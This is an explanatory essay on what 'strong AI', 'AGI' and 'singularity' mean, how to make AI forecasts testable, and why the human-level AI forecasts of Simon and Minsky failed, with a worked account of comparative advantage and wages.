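# Strong AI and the Singularity: What the Claims Mean and Why Early Forecasts of Human-Level Machines Failed

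## What strong AI, general intelligence and singularity mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do tasks that people need intelligence to do. The name comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that researchers could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They did not define intelligence, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, and early researchers often judged progress by the tasks of their own programmes.

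Researchers and philosophers have predicted machines that would equal people and others that would far surpass them. Many of the dates they gave have passed. It is hard to judge these predictions without knowing exactly what was predicted, and that is often unclear because "strong AI", "general intelligence" and "singularity" each have more than one meaning.

### Performance, minds and runaway improvement

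The simplest claim is that machines will perform every kind of intellectual work as well as people do. A machine that does so is called human-level AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the current name for the same thing, though it has several definitions, and the same system can meet one but not another.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the name strong AI to a thesis about minds, that "the appropriately programmed computer literally has cognitive states". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes this definition. Many writers use "strong AI" to mean human-level AI, which leaves Searle's thesis without a name of its own.

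The claim about runaway improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a more capable one. He called this an intelligence explosion. Later writers call its end point superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level.

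A machine could perform like a person without having a mind. Armstrong and colleagues note that Searle put no limit on machine performance; he held that even a computer with all the behaviours of a human being would not truly understand anything. Chalmers (2010) takes the opposite side on minds, but *The Singularity* sets the dispute aside and measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Having a mind would not guarantee human-level performance either. A mouse presumably has some sort of mind but cannot keep accounts or design a better version of itself, and a machine's mind might be just as limited.

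Human-level performance need not lead to an intelligence explosion either. Engineers might reach it by emulating a human brain, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers observes that, beyond a certain point, better brain emulation does not produce more intelligent systems. Engineers would then need another method to go further, and they might decide not to look for one.

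A completed intelligence explosion, as Good words it, yields machines that surpass people at everything intellectual, so human-level performance follows by definition. But runaway improvement could start in a system that is well below people overall, provided it is good at improving itself, and it could stay narrow. Chalmers points out that an ability that does not amplify itself will explode only if it is correlated with one that does. Programming skill might therefore grow rapidly without any gain in wisdom. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes an even narrower starting point, since one type needs only AI-driven improvements in software, with no automation of chip production.

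The word "general" also causes confusion. Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a common factor behind many human abilities: people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers warns that correlations found among people need not hold among machines, so a test that shows broad ability in a person may show much less in a program. Nguyen gives the example of AI systems that could solve research-level mathematics problems yet gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9. He also compares expert verdicts on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. One group of researchers thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun said current systems were less smart than a house cat. In Nguyen's view, the first verdict is about performance and LeCun's is about reasoning, but both sides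 call what they are measuring intelligence.

### Three uses of "singularity"

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion piece. Others have since used it in senses well beyond his. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted its users into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

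For I. J. Good's school, the singularity is the intelligence explosion. The core claim is that once technology improves on human intelligence, the improved minds can improve the technology, creating a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits stop the process.

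The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" more broadly. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he defined it as a future period in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. The core claim of this school is that technological change feeds on itself and so accelerates. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that a forecaster can use to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

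Vinge's singularity is a limit to prediction. On this view, minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong version holds that they will make it wholly unpredictable, because anyone who could foresee what such a mind would do would have to be equally intelligent. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves can be predicted only by someone who plays at its level. The same example shows that the strong claim goes too far, because a spectator who cannot foresee a single move can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win.

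Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. If Vinge's strong claim is right, nobody can make that forecast. If Good's is right, growth will outpace the forecast once machines do the designing. So evidence for a smooth exponential trend in computing does not support every version of the singularity, and it counts against some.

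Chalmers adds a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. Suppose designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, and he still uses "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), a critic of the whole hypothesis, describes the singularity as the result of the explosion, a break in history after which humanity's fate depends largely on its dealings with artificial agents.

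### Vinge's forecast of 1993

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, made the word "singularity" widely known. It forecast that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge named four routes: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks that wake up together with their users; computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman; and biological improvement of the human brain. He based the date largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. Because enthusiasts had already spent thirty years predicting AI within thirty years, he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

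Vinge's forecast is more precise than most, but less precise than it looks, because he gave it in more than one form. In the abstract, he forecast the means to create superhuman intelligence, which could have existed by 2023 even though no superhuman machine did. In the body of the paper, he forecast that superhuman intelligence itself would be created within the same thirty years, which have passed, and then gave the range that ends in 2030. The routes he allowed to superhuman intelligence are a larger difficulty. He thought that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If that combination counts as a superhuman intelligence, one already existed when he made the forecast.

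If the singularity did not come, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and the very powerful machines of the time would never wake up. In the same passage he allowed that there might be no singularity if Searle's critique was valid. This conflates the claim about minds with the claim about improvement. Searle argued that a program would not understand what it was doing, but his argument does not rule out such a program designing a better one.

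### From a claim to a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues count as a prediction any statement about future AI that observation could show to be false. Someone who believes it should expect to see something different from someone who does not. They sort such statements into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes give dates for particular achievements. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is one.
- Scenarios are conditional: if certain conditions hold, certain results will follow. Good's argument has this form.
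- Plans are conditionals about a course of action, for example that people can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- Issues and metastatements concern obstacles to AI, including supposed proofs that it is impossible, or the field as a whole. Armstrong and colleagues put Searle's argument mainly here.

Many claims about AI are not testable as stated, so the reader has to extract the part that is. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". Nobody can test his claim as it stands, because he set no limit on what machines could accomplish. From the intuition behind it, Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction that AI builders can test, namely that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI.

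Extracting a falsifiable version of a claim usually narrows it. For example, one mathematical argument purports to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Even if this is true, a program could still outperform every human in every situation humans will ever meet, so the argument rules out almost nothing of interest. People are tempted to narrow their friends' claims and inflate their opponents'. Armstrong and colleagues instead ask for the most reasonable falsifiable version, whoever made the claim, before considering whether it is true.

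### Six things a forecast must fix

Forecasts of human-level AI tend to have the same gaps. The following six questions apply to every case from Herbert Simon's 1957 forecasts onwards.

1. Which systems, and with what human help? A program working alone, a program whose output an expert corrects, and Vinge's scholar at a workstation are three different competitors.
2. Which tasks? "Human work" may mean desk work, all paid work, or whatever a particular test contains. A forecaster who says "most tasks" has still to say how to count them.
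3. Compared with which people? Chalmers sets human-level AI at the average human and the next stage above the most intelligent human. Good's machine had to surpass anyone, however clever. A system could spend a long time between those marks.
4. At what cost, speed and reliability? Vinge mentions the possibility of a human equivalent on weak hardware that would be literally slow. It would match people in one sense and be useless to an employer. Armstrong and colleagues cite a scenario in which human-level AI causes mass unemployment, and its conditions include that the AI is easy to copy and cheap to run.
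5. Could machines do the work, or will people use them for it? Chalmers takes it that whoever has a capacity will exercise it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Either may be missing. He admits that the line blurs, because a shortage of resources can mean that a capacity goes unused or that it was never there.
6. By when, and with what probability? Vinge's "surprised" suggests a probability without giving one. Nor is every percentage a probability: Armstrong and colleagues report that Alan Turing forecast in 1950 a 30% pass rate by 2000 on his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The 30% there measures how well the machine does, which belongs under the fourth question.

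In an invented example, someone forecasts that "machines will match human work by 2035", and at the end of that year everyone agrees on the facts. Any firm can rent AI systems that do 95% of desk tasks as well as an average worker, faster and for less than that worker's wage, if a person checks the results. The best engineers and lawyers still do better work, and no robot can rewire an old house. Employers give machines only a fifth of desk work because of liability rules and customers' wishes.

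| Question | A reading that makes the forecast true | A reading that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and help | AI whose output a person checks | AI working alone |
| Tasks | Nine in ten desk tasks | All tasks in all paid occupations |
| People | A worker of middling skill | The best in each occupation |
| Cost, speed, reliability | Cheaper and faster, with a checker to catch errors | Cheaper and faster, with no more errors than an expert makes |
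| Could or will | Machines could do the work | Machines do most of the work |
| Date and probability | End of 2035, stated as certain | End of 2035, stated as certain |

A newspaper reader could take the sentence either way, so two people who bet on it could agree on every fact about 2035 and still both think they had won. One change, rather than five, is enough to reverse the verdict. If "could do the work" becomes "do most of the work" and the rest of the middle column stays the same, the forecast is false, because employers have handed over only a fifth of it.

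A forecast with a stated probability needs yet another test. If the forecaster had given the event a 70% chance, its failure to happen would not by itself show a mistake, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. The test would require a run of the same person's 70% forecasts, to see whether about seven in ten came true.

The answers to the six questions have to come from what the forecaster wrote at the time, because once the date has passed, a forecaster has reason to prefer the answers in the middle column and a critic those in the right-hand column. Armstrong and colleagues use the original wording and disregard the forecaster's later clarifications, since people misremember their failed predictions as correct. If the original wording leaves a question open and the answer would change the verdict, the forecast has no single verdict.

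## Herbert Simon's forecasts of 1957 and 1960

Herbert Simon was an American economist and political scientist who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. He shared the 1975 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, with Allen Newell, his partner in AI research, and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Between 1957 and 1960 he made several forecasts of what computers would do, which covered different subjects and did not all turn out the same way.

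### The programs behind the forecasts

By 1954 Simon had decided that the best way to understand how people make decisions was to simulate the process on a computer, according to the biographical chapter *Herbert Simon*. He met Newell at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and brought him to Pittsburgh as a doctoral student. In January 1956, according to *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for *Omni* magazine (Stewart, 1994), Simon walked into a class on mathematical modelling and announced that he had built a machine that could think.

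Simon had a program, the Logic Theorist, which he wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw of RAND to look for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. There are far too many possible sequences of steps to try them all, so the program relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the steps most likely to lead to a proof. Burck (1964) reports in a *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, that the program found its own proofs for some of the theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. At least one of these proofs was shorter and more elegant than theirs.

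Simon and Newell meant their next program, the General Problem Solver, to reason about many kinds of problems. It looked for a way to get closer to a goal and, if something stood in the way, treated the obstacle as a smaller problem to solve first. Someone who wants to hang a picture but has no nail does the same when they go to find one. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT used the method in a program that imitated an officer who chose shares for a bank's trust accounts. Burck writes that in several tests Clarkson's program predicted the officer's choices with astonishing accuracy, down to the number of shares. Both programs belong to symbolic AI, the early approach in which programs manipulate symbols by rules that people wrote.

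### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell wrote the 1957 talk together, and Simon delivered it at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. The society's members used mathematics to help managers with what the two men called well-structured problems, which can be put into numbers and solved by known methods. But most of an executive's decisions involve ill-structured problems. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has to find words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Simon told his audience that computers could now begin to work on these problems too, since a heuristic program does not need a method that is sure to work.

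The blog Conversable Economist reprinted long passages of the talk in 2020, including Simon's evidence. He admitted that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. One could tell the letter O from the letter A, the Logic Theorist could prove theorems, and another program designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. One played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music using rules of counterpoint that Simon believed to be Palestrina's, and someone whose judgement he trusted had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting.

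On the strength of these programs and the speed of research, he made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would discover an important new mathematical theorem and prove it.
- A computer would compose music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value.
- Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative descriptions of such programs.

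The first three are milestones, single dated achievements that people take as signs of progress towards human-level AI. Simon also made a much broader claim. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This claim is harder to check than the ten-year predictions, because he gave no date for it and a machine could cover the whole range while doing most of it badly. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, finds it unclear what Simon meant.

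The ten years from the talk ended in 1967. Burck used the same date, writing in October 1964 that the forecast had three years to go and that Simon was sticking to it. *What Is a Computer?* (2013), a reading list for a University at Buffalo philosophy course, counts from the published version and gives 1968. The extra year does not change the outcome of any of the four predictions.

**Chess.** In 1964, Burck reported, no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice. In 1997, forty years after the talk, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, whom most people regarded as the best human player, in a six-game match. That October, in a message to an internet mailing list titled *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) judged that the prediction had arguably come true, although the match was not for an official title. Crocker (1997) replied that it would take a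 few more years, because IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of the world championship. They disagreed about what "champion" means. Deep Blue never held the title, though Simon's proviso about the rules might excuse that. If the word means the strongest player, computers have been champions since about the turn of the century.

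Deep Blue's victory did not settle whether Simon had been right about how a computer would win. He expected it to use heuristics, but many people attributed the victory to sheer speed. Simon and Seirawan (1997) disputed this in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. They noted that members of the Deep Blue team claimed important advances in the program's knowledge of chess between its two matches with Kasparov, and that the program followed up an average of only four or five moves at each turn, a small fraction of the legal moves in a typical position. But this figure includes the effect of the alpha-beta algorithm, which discards lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, so some of the narrowing required no knowledge of chess.

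Simon predicted that a computer would both discover and prove a theorem. The closest match Sullivan found is the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that Herbert Robbins of Harvard posed in the 1930s and that some of the best mathematicians of the century failed to solve. A program at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof in 1996, but it had not discovered the theorem, since Robbins had supplied the statement. Mathematicians had also used computers to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, but people did much of the thinking.

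**Music.** Sullivan could not think of an example and asked whether anyone on the list could. Simon had not specified which critics, or how many, would have to accept the music. One judge had already favoured the Illinois computer's music when Simon spoke, so on the most generous reading his prediction was close to true at the time. If critics in general had to agree, Simon's own evidence fell far short.

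**Psychology.** The exact wording matters most for this prediction. Conversable Economist's quotation breaks off at "qualitative statements", which would include almost any theory a psychologist could put into words. In Sullivan's fuller version, the statements have to be about computer programs. Sullivan still found the prediction hard to assess because psychology is so varied, but he noted that computer models of thought had become influential. Influence alone wouldn't fulfill the prediction, because "most theories" means a majority, and checking that would require counting theories.

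### Simon's defence of his record

According to a footnote in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002), Simon said in the 1994 *Omni* interview that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which he said was off by only a factor of four.

No computer had yet beaten the world champion in a match when Simon gave this interview. His excuse implied a new forecast of 1997, four times ten years after 1957, and that forecast was exactly right. The excuse is weaker as a defence of the 1957 predictions, because each of the four had a limit of ten years, and a prediction that comes true in its fortieth year has failed. Sullivan's best candidate for the theorem dates from two years after the interview, so Simon must have been counting some other proof. Without the deadlines, he had claimed only that computers would do these things eventually,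 and even many sceptics about the pace of research could have agreed with that.

A factor of four also sounds smaller than a delay of thirty years, which is how much longer a company that had planned for a computer chess champion in 1967 would have had to wait.

When William Rapaport of the University at Buffalo asked where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon (1998) advised him by email to read the whole article, adding that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test. Reading the article does clarify their subject, because it is about management and the kinds of judgement that managers thought no machine could share. But it does not change the dates, because Simon used the words "within ten years" in all four predictions.

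### One sentence and two deadlines

Simon's most famous forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965. *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in AGIRecord's online tracker of AI predictions, also gives that date, with 1985 as the deadline.

The date comes from a reprint. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon (1965) collected three pieces on the subject, which *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems* lists. One is about the long-range economic effects of automation. The other two had come out in 1960:

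- "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" was Simon's essay for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's Graduate School of Industrial Administration. The editors wanted to know what companies would be like in 1985.
- *The New Science of Management Decision* was a fifty-page book, the third in a series called the Ford Distinguished Lectures.

Both contain a forecast about machines and human work, so they are easy to confuse. Muehlhauser, who went back to the original sources of many early predictions, traces the famous sentence to Simon (1960), *The New Science of Management Decision*. *This week in The History of AI*, an item from an online history series, names the same book. The lines around the sentence also suit a lecture, since Simon says he does not have time to report his analysis of future occupations in detail. He did analyse them at length in the Corporation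 essay, where Langlois finds a different deadline, "much less than twenty-five years".

The deadline for the famous forecast was therefore 1980. The mistaken date of 1985 comes from counting twenty years from the reprint. It looks plausible partly because the other essay's forecasts extended to 1985.

By 1985, machines still could not do all the work that people can do, so the forecast fails whether its twenty years began in 1960 or 1965. The correct starting date, 1960, matters for judging what Simon could have known. The Logic Theorist was then four years old, and his chess prediction had seven years to run. Someone making the same forecast in 1965 would have seen another five years of slow progress. Simon reprinted the forecast that year, which suggests that he still believed it, but its twenty years still run from 1960.

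### What he claimed in 1960

The two texts contain at least five claims, and the famous sentence is only one of them.

| Claim | Text | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could replace people in every function of an organisation | Corporation essay | Well before 1985 | Failed |
| Machines could do any work a person can do | *New Science* | 1980 | Failed |
| Machines would match the brain's problem-solving | Corporation essay | 1970 | Failed |
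| Eyes, hands and legs would take much longer | Corporation essay | None | Right about the order |
| People would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage | Both | 1980 to 1985 | Broadly right |

The first two claims concern what machines could technically do if someone built and paid for them. Simon wrote that predicting machines able to think and decide "says nothing of how we shall use them". To refute him, a critic therefore has to show that nobody could have built the machines with any reasonable effort, not just that companies in 1985 still employed people. For most jobs, this is easy to show. The functions of an organisation include repairing the boiler and calming an angry customer, and seventeen years after the later deadline, Langlois judged that machines were still far from duplicating human perception and movement.

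The claim about the brain failed sooner. Simon wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling within ten years. Langlois remarks that people do not remember the 1970s for that, and that whether it had happened even by 2002 depends on what counts as duplicating. Simon was writing about the capabilities of the brain, and a few programs for logic and checkers do not come near those. His forecast could be called correct only on a very weak reading, in which solving some of the problems that people solve is enough. The word "surprising" also leaves the probability unspecified, as it did in Vinge's forecast.

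Simon also expected an extensive and well-tested theory of how people think, including how thought interacts with emotions, attitudes and values. He allowed the longer period for this, "much less than twenty-five years". This forecast is hard to judge because he did not say how extensive the theory would have to be.

Simon did not lose confidence when the deadlines passed. *Computer intelligence* (Staples, 1983), an interview published in a computing magazine that August, opens with his statement that there were "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. This may well be right, but it has no date, so nothing that happened in 1980 could disprove it. Researchers still argue about why the forecasts with deadlines failed, a debate that goes back to 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of symbolic AI.

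### Did "any work" include eyes, hands and legs?

In the Corporation essay, Simon thought that machines would match the brain fairly soon, but that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". This looks like a retreat, because a machine that can do any work would need hands for jobs such as bricklaying, and so would also be much further off.

Simon expected the brain within ten years and everything else within twenty, or within "much less than twenty-five", which leaves roughly the 1970s for eyes, hands and legs. These dates are only just consistent if "much further" means about twice as far, and they contradict each other if it means several decades. He gave no separate date for eyes, hands and legs, so his wording doesn't show which he meant.

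Another of Simon's arguments makes the contradiction less likely. He wrote that a machine can be made to work in a complicated environment either by making it adaptable or by simplifying the environment. Langlois illustrates this with the American West. Early explorers crossed rough country on foot, relying on the flexibility of human legs. Railway companies later moved far more people and goods without building machines that could walk, because they levelled the ground and laid tracks. Similarly, a factory does not need a robot that can recognise parts in a jumbled heap if every part arrives in the same position.

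Many jobs can be changed like this, but "any work" includes the ones that cannot. A plumber in an old house has to work with the pipes as they are. So even if Simon had been right about the brain, the difficulty of duplicating eyes and hands would have made the larger claim fail. He was right that eyes and hands were the harder problem, but duplicating the brain also turned out to be much harder than he thought.

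### Why people would still have jobs

In the seldom-quoted lines after the famous sentence, Simon says he expected that once machines could do everything, human labour would go where it had a comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they are relatively better at it than at another task, compared with a rival, even if the rival is better at both. The economist David Ricardo is usually credited with the principle. Langlois gives the example of an executive who types faster than her secretary. She should still leave the typing to him if her lead over him in management is greater, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend managing.

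Simon and Newell had reasoned similarly a year earlier. In RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), they predicted that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

Simon gave a hypothetical example in which computers are 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic and 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. He concluded that the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees would fall and the number of stenographers would rise, even though computers are far better at both jobs.

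A hypothetical office with one hour of computer time and 200 hours of human labour shows why. One unit of work is the amount a person does in an hour. The office needs 100 units of dictation and as much bookkeeping as possible.

- If the computer takes the dictation, its hour produces the 100 units. The people spend all 200 hours on bookkeeping and produce 200 units of it.
- If the computer does the bookkeeping, its hour produces 1,000 units. The people spend 100 hours on the dictation and the other 100 on bookkeeping, which makes 1,100 units of bookkeeping in all.

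The second arrangement gives the office the same amount of dictation and 900 more units of bookkeeping. The office loses ten units of bookkeeping for each unit of dictation the computer takes, but only one for each unit a person takes. As long as computer time is scarce, the office should use the computer where its advantage over a person is greatest.

In Simon's second example, computers are 100 times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, and their decisions are equally good. The computers will then make the investments and the executives will listen to the grievances. Simon also counted flexible problem-solving among people's greatest comparative advantages, and on the next page predicted that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within ten years. Langlois points out that both claims can be true, because people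 can have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything.

### What happens to wages when machines are cheap

Simon's example covers which jobs people do but not what those jobs pay, which depends on the price of computer time.

A computer does an hour's worth of human dictation in a hundredth of an hour, and no employer will pay a person more than the computer would cost for the same work. An hour of human dictation can therefore earn at most a hundredth of the price of a computer-hour. For bookkeeping, the limit is a thousandth.

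| Price of a computer-hour | Most a person can earn per hour of bookkeeping | Most a person can earn per hour of dictation |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2 | $20 |
| $100 | 10 cents | $1 |
| $1 | 0.1 cent | 1 cent |

Dictation pays up to ten times as much as bookkeeping in every row, so people who have to work will always prefer it. Comparative advantage determines that preference, but not how far down the table the economy goes.

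When there are too few computers for all the work customers want done, customers bid against one another and the price of a computer-hour stays high. A stenographer can then earn a living because computer time is worth more in other work. But computers, unlike Langlois's executive, can be manufactured. If factories keep making them until an hour costs $1, a company that wants more dictation will rent more computer time, and an hour of human dictation will be worth one cent. Comparative advantage still holds and the job still exists, but only at that wage.

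One cent would buy more than it does now. An hour of dictation would still pay for ten hours' worth of bookkeeping, as it does in every row of the table, because the price of bookkeeping falls as far as the wage. People could still afford as much of what machines supply at almost no cost, but they could afford less of anything whose price does not fall with the price of computing, such as land. At one cent an hour, a monthly rent of $1,000 would take 100,000 hours to earn, which is more than eleven years of nonstop work.

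The result assumes that the machine's work is as good as the person's, that machine time is plentiful at the low price, and that customers do not mind which they get. If people insist on a human nurse or a human judge, those jobs can keep their wages, because even a very fast machine is no substitute. A lasting shortage of chips or electricity would also hold up the price of machine time and therefore the limit on wages. Simon might have argued that any of these assumptions would fail, but that does not follow from comparative advantage alone.

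Simon did not expect wages to collapse. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) teased the economist Robert Heilbroner for fearing that automation would produce more than people could use. He asked whether the two of them would have difficulty spending $14,000 a year, the average he expected for 1986, or $28,000, the average he expected for 2006. He wrote that the economic problems of this generation and the next were problems of scarcity, not of "intolerable abundance". This view was reasonable for an economy in which most machines needed people to run them, but it is less obviously right for the economy he had forecast in 1960, in which machines could do any work by 1980.

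In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) use his phrase for the outcome he had dismissed. They describe two possible futures. In one, people move from old work to new, as they have before, and the difficulty is managing the change. In the other, human expertise loses its economic value because machines are more capable and cheaper, as in the bottom row of the table. Labour would no longer be scarce, though other things still would be. The central problem would be keeping a democracy stable when most adults could no longer earn a good income from their work.

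### Was the forecast exaggerated?

Muehlhauser believes that later writers often exaggerate the hype in some early AI forecasts, and Simon's famous sentence is one of his main examples. He argues that, in context, the sentence may not be about human-level AI, because Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage in many areas. These included some manual work on rough ground, the control of some machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of unstructured problem-solving, and face-to-face services.

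The context shows that Simon expected people to still have jobs in 1980, though the sentence read alone may suggest that machines would be doing all the work. This does not weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do. In his own example, the computer is 100 times faster than people at the very job they keep, so people having a comparative advantage in a job is no evidence that machines would be unable to do it. Simon wrote that "technologically" machines could do any work, while "economically" people would keep some of it. The technological claim was wrong.

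Simon expected a machine that could do everything by 1980, but other forecasts of the time were more cautious. In a 1960 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that a US Air Force study group expected it to be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance.

Langlois calls Simon's capability forecasts "strident", but he thinks the economic predictions in the Corporation essay hold up remarkably well. Simon expected people to move from routine work into work that was hard to make routine. Some would handle small or awkward tasks that were not worth automating. Others would maintain the machines, design products and organisations, or deal with other people, and managers would spend less time on supervision. "Perhaps more of us will be salesmen", he wrote. Langlois thinks Simon was describing the service economy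 forty years early.

He also explains that this happened because fast machines need predictable inputs, so a company puts people between the machines and an unpredictable world. A doctor, for example, turns a patient's complaints and test results into a diagnosis that nurses and pharmacists can act on. The people who remain have fewer routine tasks and more of the exceptions. Pin-making, a trade that Adam Smith made famous, shows how far this can go. In Smith's day ten workers made about 48,000 pins a day. By 1980 one person looking after 24 machines could make about six million, and the job had become dealing with whatever went wrong.

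Langlois supports his verdict with cases like these rather than employment figures, so it is a judgement about the general direction of change, and as such it seems fair. Simon saw in 1960 that computers would change what people did at work without causing the mass idleness that many of his contemporaries feared.

Simon correctly predicted which jobs people would keep, but this does not show that he was right about the reason. He expected machines to be able to do the flexible jobs but to be more useful elsewhere. In 1985 machines still could not do flexible work such as repairing a boiler, so companies did not have to decide whether to use them for it. Langlois argues that building narrow machines would make economic sense whatever the limits of AI, and he may be right. But as long as machines cannot do the flexible work, the economic explanation and the simpler one, that machines lack the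 ability, lead to the same list of jobs, so the list's accuracy cannot show which is correct. Testing Simon's explanation would require machines that can do any work a person can do, which he had expected by 1980.

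## The scored record of forecasts, from Minsky to Kurzweil

Simon's forecasts are among the most quoted of the early period, but they do not show how many of his colleagues agreed with him or how well other forecasters did. Muehlhauser dates the peak of optimism to 1956–1973, when some of the first AI researchers thought that human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. He also found that the vast majority of early publications gave no opinion on how fast the field would advance. The researchers who published a date may therefore have been unusually optimistic.

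### Minsky's forecasts

Marvin Minsky proposed the Dartmouth workshop with McCarthy and two other colleagues. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon shared this view. Saying "may" committed him to very little, because the forecast allows for this not happening.

At a panel discussion the same year, Minsky came close to saying that the hardware already existed. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung smartphone of the 2010s is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Minsky also offered to bet that the 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how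 long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

In 1967 Minsky was "convinced" that within a generation machines would handle all but a few "compartments of intellect" and researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which puts the deadline in the 1990s. "Few" and "substantially" are vague, but the forecast failed even on a generous reading. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, which included getting machines to use language and form concepts.

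### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme forecast under Minsky's name appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, an experimental robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising, in three to eight years, a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. This forecast is easier to check than most because it includes a standard of comparison, some tasks and a deadline of 1978. It was wrong, although Minsky said he never made it.

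Muehlhauser collected the evidence about the quotation. According to two histories of AI, Minsky vehemently denied it when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, a Stanford researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He added that Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, although the laboratory was changing computers at the time and had demonstrated nothing to him. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It credits Shakey with being able to explore the moon for months by itself, but according to one of the histories, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

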